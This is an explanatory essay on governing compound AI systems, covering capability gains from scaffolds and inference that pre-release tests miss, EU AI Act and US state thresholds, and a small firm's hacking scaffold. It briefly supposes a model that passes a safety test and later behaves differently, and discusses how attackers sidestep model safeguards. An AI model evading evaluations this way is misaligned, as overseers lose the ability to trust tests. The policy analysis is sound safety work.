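Independent checks also cost money. A commenter on Drexler's essay estimated that an open agency would need perhaps 10 to 20 times as much hardware. At that rate, a 2-cent refund decision would cost 20 to 40 cents. The shop might reasonably pay this for a refund on a $900 refrigerator and let a single agent handle refunds on $5 mugs, as long as the payment tool limits how many mugs the agent can refund in a day.

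## Which laws and safety checks reach compound systems

The online shop can decide for itself how carefully to check a refund. When a system could seriously harm outsiders, governments also want to influence such decisions, and most of their rules for advanced AI focus on the model. Under this approach, which Goemans and colleagues call model-level governance, a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it and adds safeguards, such as training it to refuse certain requests or protecting its parameters from theft.

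The approach assumes that a model's abilities depend mainly on the computation and data used to train it. If so, a test before release will reveal most of what people can later do with the model, and it makes sense to regulate the few companies that can afford the training. Goemans and colleagues describe three ways this can go wrong. The developer may miss an ability that users later bring out, it may find a dangerous ability but be unable to block it, or the abilities it misses may become more harmful. Their paper is mostly about missed abilities.

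### Gains that tests before release can miss

Goemans and colleagues sort non-model gains by source. Inference gains come from using more computation when the model runs. A developer that gives a model ten tries at each task may not see what an attacker could get from ten thousand. Extra computation also helps weaker models catch up with stronger ones, which is a problem for model-level governance because it works best when developers can still control the strongest models. An attacker who can't get around the safeguards on a company's model may be able to download an open-weight model and run it for longer.

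System-level gains come from scaffolds, tools or further training for a narrow job. The model's developer has to guess what thousands of outsiders will build with it, and each better model makes more designs worth trying.

An asset gain comes from something the developer doesn't have, such as a government's file of undisclosed software flaws or its data on dangerous pathogens. The developer can't test the model with material it isn't allowed to see, though few other organisations could use it either. Goemans and colleagues say the gain could be large, citing Davidson and colleagues for a case where specialised data helped as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training compute would. That figure seems to come from an estimate of 1,700 times for a maths test, one of a set of estimates that Davidson and colleagues considered partly implausible. The data were carefully cleaned scientific papers,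 so the example is weak evidence of how much state secrets would help.

Other gains may matter more later. A model that controls a robot could injure someone by mistake. A model that keeps learning while in use could pass a safety test and behave differently a few days later. Goemans and colleagues also expect effects from very wide use that no test of a single model could predict.

### What triggers the European rules

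The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems. Under a rough test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. Makers of such models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The guidelines aren't binding on companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

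The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk". Its maker must then test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Under *Article 51*, the European Commission can also put a model in this category because of its capabilities or impact.

The European Union's July 2026 amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, and left the 10^25 compute threshold in place. The threshold may still change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of it among the year's priorities, but gave less priority to the criteria for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act, calls for benchmarks to supplement the threshold.

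The rules for systems depend mostly on their purpose. Uses such as hiring and credit scoring count as high-risk and bring much stricter duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the July changes moved many high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028. The Commission is still working out how to classify borderline systems and published draft guidelines on this in May, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

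The Act can apply when a high-risk system gets a new scaffold. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a "substantial modification" as an unplanned change that affects a system's compliance or its intended purpose. If a company gave its hiring system tools to search applicants' social media, the change could well qualify, but adding the same tools to a system outside the high-risk list would not.

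The Commission's method of counting training compute also treats scaffolds unevenly. If a developer runs a scaffold to produce private training examples, the compute used counts towards the next model's total. If the scaffold generates 100 answers and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. But if a customer runs the same scaffold to do a job, none of the compute counts. A developer that trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one also doesn't have to include the compute that trained the larger model.

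### A small firm and an open-weight model

Suppose a firm with five employees downloads an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The Commission's guidelines estimate the training compute of such models as six times the parameters times the tokens:

6 × (30 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^24 operations

The firm builds a scaffold that lets the model read a program's code, try to break into a test copy and learn from failed attempts. With the scaffold, the model finds 50% of serious flaws, up from 5%, without any new training. The firm sells the product to companies that want to check their own software, but a buyer could also use it to attack someone else's.

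Under the EU rules for models, the firm takes on a model maker's duties if it modifies the model enough. The rough threshold is a third of the original training compute, here 9 × 10^23 operations. The firm has used no compute to modify the model. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens would have used about 0.0007% of the original compute. To reach the threshold, the firm would have to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes cases where a modifier takes on these duties as exceptional.

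The European Commission starts from the broader question of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A scaffold doesn't change the model itself, so this principle doesn't cover it. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original maker can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This suggests that the maker can foresee the effects of smaller ones, which is doubtful. In Davidson and colleagues' survey, no technique with an estimated one-time compute requirement needed more than about 10% of the original training compute, so all of these techniques would fall below the threshold, including those with very large gains.

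The firm is also the provider of an AI system, but finding software flaws is not in itself a high-risk use. The use could become high-risk if, for example, the firm sold the product as a safety component for a power grid. If the firm gave the system away under a free and open-source licence, the Act would apply only if the system's use was high-risk, prohibited or subject to the transparency rules.

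As an exception, the Commission would treat the firm as the model's provider, responsible for the whole model, if the model's maker had clearly ruled out use in the EU and the firm sold its product there anyway. This would apply however little the scaffold added.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Building a scaffold doesn't count as training, so the law doesn't cover a firm that only builds scaffolds. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's definitions closely, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Any other state that copied this training threshold would also exclude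 such a firm.

Assuming that the model's maker released it under a free and open-source licence, the duties look like this:

| Law | The model's maker | The small firm |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for models | A copyright policy and a summary of the training data | Nothing |
| EU rules for systems | Nothing, unless it also supplies a system | Little, unless the product's use brings extra duties |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing | Nothing |
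| New York's RAISE Act | Nothing | Nothing |

A larger model would add duties to the maker's column. If training took 3 × 10^25 operations, European law would require the maker to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the open-source licence would no longer exempt it from documenting the model. At 2 × 10^26, a rich maker would also have duties in California and New York. The firm's column would stay the same, even though the firm's scaffold made the product dangerous.

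The gap is therefore that nobody has to test the finished product's ability to attack computers before the firm sells it, or warn a regulator about the jump from 5% to 50%. The Commission could designate the model as a systemic risk, but the new duties would fall on its maker, which can't take back copies that people have already downloaded. Someone who uses the product to break into a bank still commits a crime, and the firm may be liable for a defective product, but these laws mostly take effect after the damage.

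Even clear duties depend on enforcement. The European Commission has been able to fine model makers since 2 August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office had relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expected to continue them.

The Act might not cover the firm's customers and rivals either. It excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the organisations with the most to gain from secret data are often military or intelligence agencies.

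### Who else could check

Goemans and colleagues suggest several other places to check for danger. The most obvious is the company that builds the system. It knows what its scaffold does, which tools the scaffold includes and how much it improves the model, so the company could run tests that nobody is currently required to run. The model's developer could help by publishing what it tested and with which scaffolds.

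A regulator would have difficulty picking out the few firms that matter from all the makers of ordinary apps. Goemans and colleagues would focus on systems for coding, cybersecurity and AI research that are much more capable than the model inside them. A regulator could use a test to decide which products to cover, such as whether a product finds far more software flaws than its model does in a simple public scaffold. It would have to choose that scaffold carefully, because a poor one would make almost any product look like a big improvement.

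A law could also regulate the whole organisation, by requiring it to register, have a safety team or review a product again when a new scaffold unlocks an unexpected ability. A reviewer inside a large company can see several projects at once and may notice that two harmless-looking tools become dangerous when combined. But regulating organisations works poorly for open-weight models, where no single organisation is in charge. Registration could also turn into paperwork that OpenAI can easily handle but that is too much for a firm with five employees.

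Rules for agents would focus on what each agent may do and on whose behalf. They could limit its permissions, give it a unique identity and set standards for how it communicates with other agents. A bank could then trace a strange payment request to the company that sent the agent. Goemans and colleagues also want more tests of agents working together.

Khoo and colleagues suggest setting controls according to what an agent can do rather than which tools it has, because a tool may allow many actions, some of which other tools also allow. For example, an agent that can run code, search the internet and change system settings would need stricter controls than one that only summarises documents, whatever software they use. This approach would pick out the small firm's product even though the model hasn't changed. However, the approach is voluntary, and they expect significant risk to remain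 after an organisation applies several controls. An attacker who runs the scaffold privately can ignore the permissions and remove any identity the agent carries.

Cloud companies, which rent out the chips, could notice some of these attackers by verifying who their customers are, scanning a limited set of activity for signs of misuse, or looking for unusual patterns of computation. Each check is weak alone because misuse is rare. Suppose 10 of 100,000 customers are planning attacks, and a scanner flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. It flags 9 attackers and about 1,000 innocent customers. If 80% of the flagged attackers also show a spike in computation, but only 5% of the flagged innocent customers do, then investigating only the customers with both signs narrows the list to about 7 attackers and 50 innocent customers.

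This calculation assumes the two signals are independent among innocent customers, but they wouldn't be. A legitimate security company also uses a lot of computation to search code for flaws, so it would often trigger both. Goemans and colleagues would therefore consider whether a verified customer has a good reason for such work. They concede that privacy law, contracts and cost could still make the monitoring impractical, and that misuse may not need enough computation to stand out. Cloud companies also can't monitor small models that people run on their own computers.

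The remaining option is to make attacks less harmful, whichever model or scaffold the attacker uses. Goemans and colleagues' paper gives a biological example, the US government's AI Action Plan, which requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. A hospital could limit the harm from cyberattacks by installing security updates faster and keeping backups offline. Such measures don't require anyone to know about the small firm, but they are slow to introduce everywhere and don't stop the firm from selling its product to an attacker.

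### Changing the tests

Developers can also improve their own tests without waiting for a new law. Goemans and colleagues doubt that testing can reveal the absolute limit of a model's abilities, because there is always another scaffold to try. They note that developers increasingly ask what an attacker with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. A developer might give three engineers $50,000 of inference compute and two months to build the best hacking system they can. If they fail, a lone criminal with less money will probably fail too, though a government might still succeed.

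The result can become outdated quickly, because once the small firm's product is on sale, a criminal can buy in an afternoon what the three engineers couldn't build in two months. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest that developers monitor leaderboards, research papers and public code, and retest released models when someone finds a better technique. If customers use a model through the developer's own service, the developer can respond to a bad result with new restrictions the same day, but for an open-weight model the result is mainly useful as a warning to others.

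Davidson and colleagues recommend testing a model with the best techniques available and treating the result as a lower bound. They also suggest a safety buffer, so that protective measures start before a model reaches the level the developer considers dangerous. For example, if that level is a score of 60% on a hacking test, and the developer expects new scaffolds to add up to 20 points before the next full test, the developer should restrict the model at 40%.

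Anthropic built a different version of this buffer into its 2023 safety policy. Under that policy, a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and it reached the threshold once it passed half the tasks. With a 10% success rate, a model has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 independent tries. In hacking, the attacker usually has a good verifier, because it's clear whether a break-in worked.

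Choosing the size of the buffer is harder, because the gain from a new scaffold varies so much. A buffer that is too large would restrict many useful and harmless models. Davidson and colleagues think developers may need a smaller buffer if they monitor how customers use a model and can limit risky uses. By that reasoning, the developer of an open-weight model needs a larger buffer. It can't restrict the model after release, so the buffer has to cover every scaffold that people may build around it.

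Forecasts could help set the size. Goemans and colleagues think forecasts are most promising for gains from inference, which sometimes follow regular curves, and less promising for gains from new scaffolds. They don't think forecasts are reliable enough yet to base major safety decisions on.

### Whether the model is still the main constraint

Critics of this broader approach could argue that the base model still limits what any scaffold can do. Most of the impressive scaffolds, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. If so, regulators can keep focusing on the companies that train those models. Goemans and colleagues accept that the model remains important and want to add to the existing rules, not replace them. They reply that as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the most capable systems still depend on the best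 models.

The objection is fairly strong for closed models that the developer tests properly. METR's trials suggest that a decent plain scaffold shows most of what a model can do in ordinary software work, so a careful test before release needn't miss much of that ability. The objection is weaker for less familiar tasks, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed, and weaker still for open-weight models, whose makers can't block an ability that someone discovers a year after release.

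Critics can also say that the alternatives are premature or won't work, because there are too many system builders to supervise, cloud monitoring faces serious legal problems, and a patchwork of new rules could waste the time of the few people who understand the risks. Goemans and colleagues admit that not all their proposals are ready, but they argue for preparing now because waiting until model-level governance has clearly failed would leave governments without a replacement.

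That reply could justify preparing for almost anything, so it doesn't show which measures to fund first. Retesting models and using a safety buffer need no new authority, and companies can already limit what their own agents may do. A narrow duty to test products that greatly improve a model's hacking ability would require a new law, but it would apply to the small firm before its product goes on sale. General monitoring of cloud customers looks much harder to justify until someone shows that it can find attackers without exposing thousands of innocent customers.

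Most of the paper's authors work at Google DeepMind, which could benefit if some of its responsibilities moved to the companies that build on its models. But they would keep the rules for model developers, and the gap in the small firm's case comes from the laws themselves. A sensible division would leave each company responsible for what it can test. The model's maker can test the model in good public scaffolds, but only the firm can test its own scaffold before selling it.
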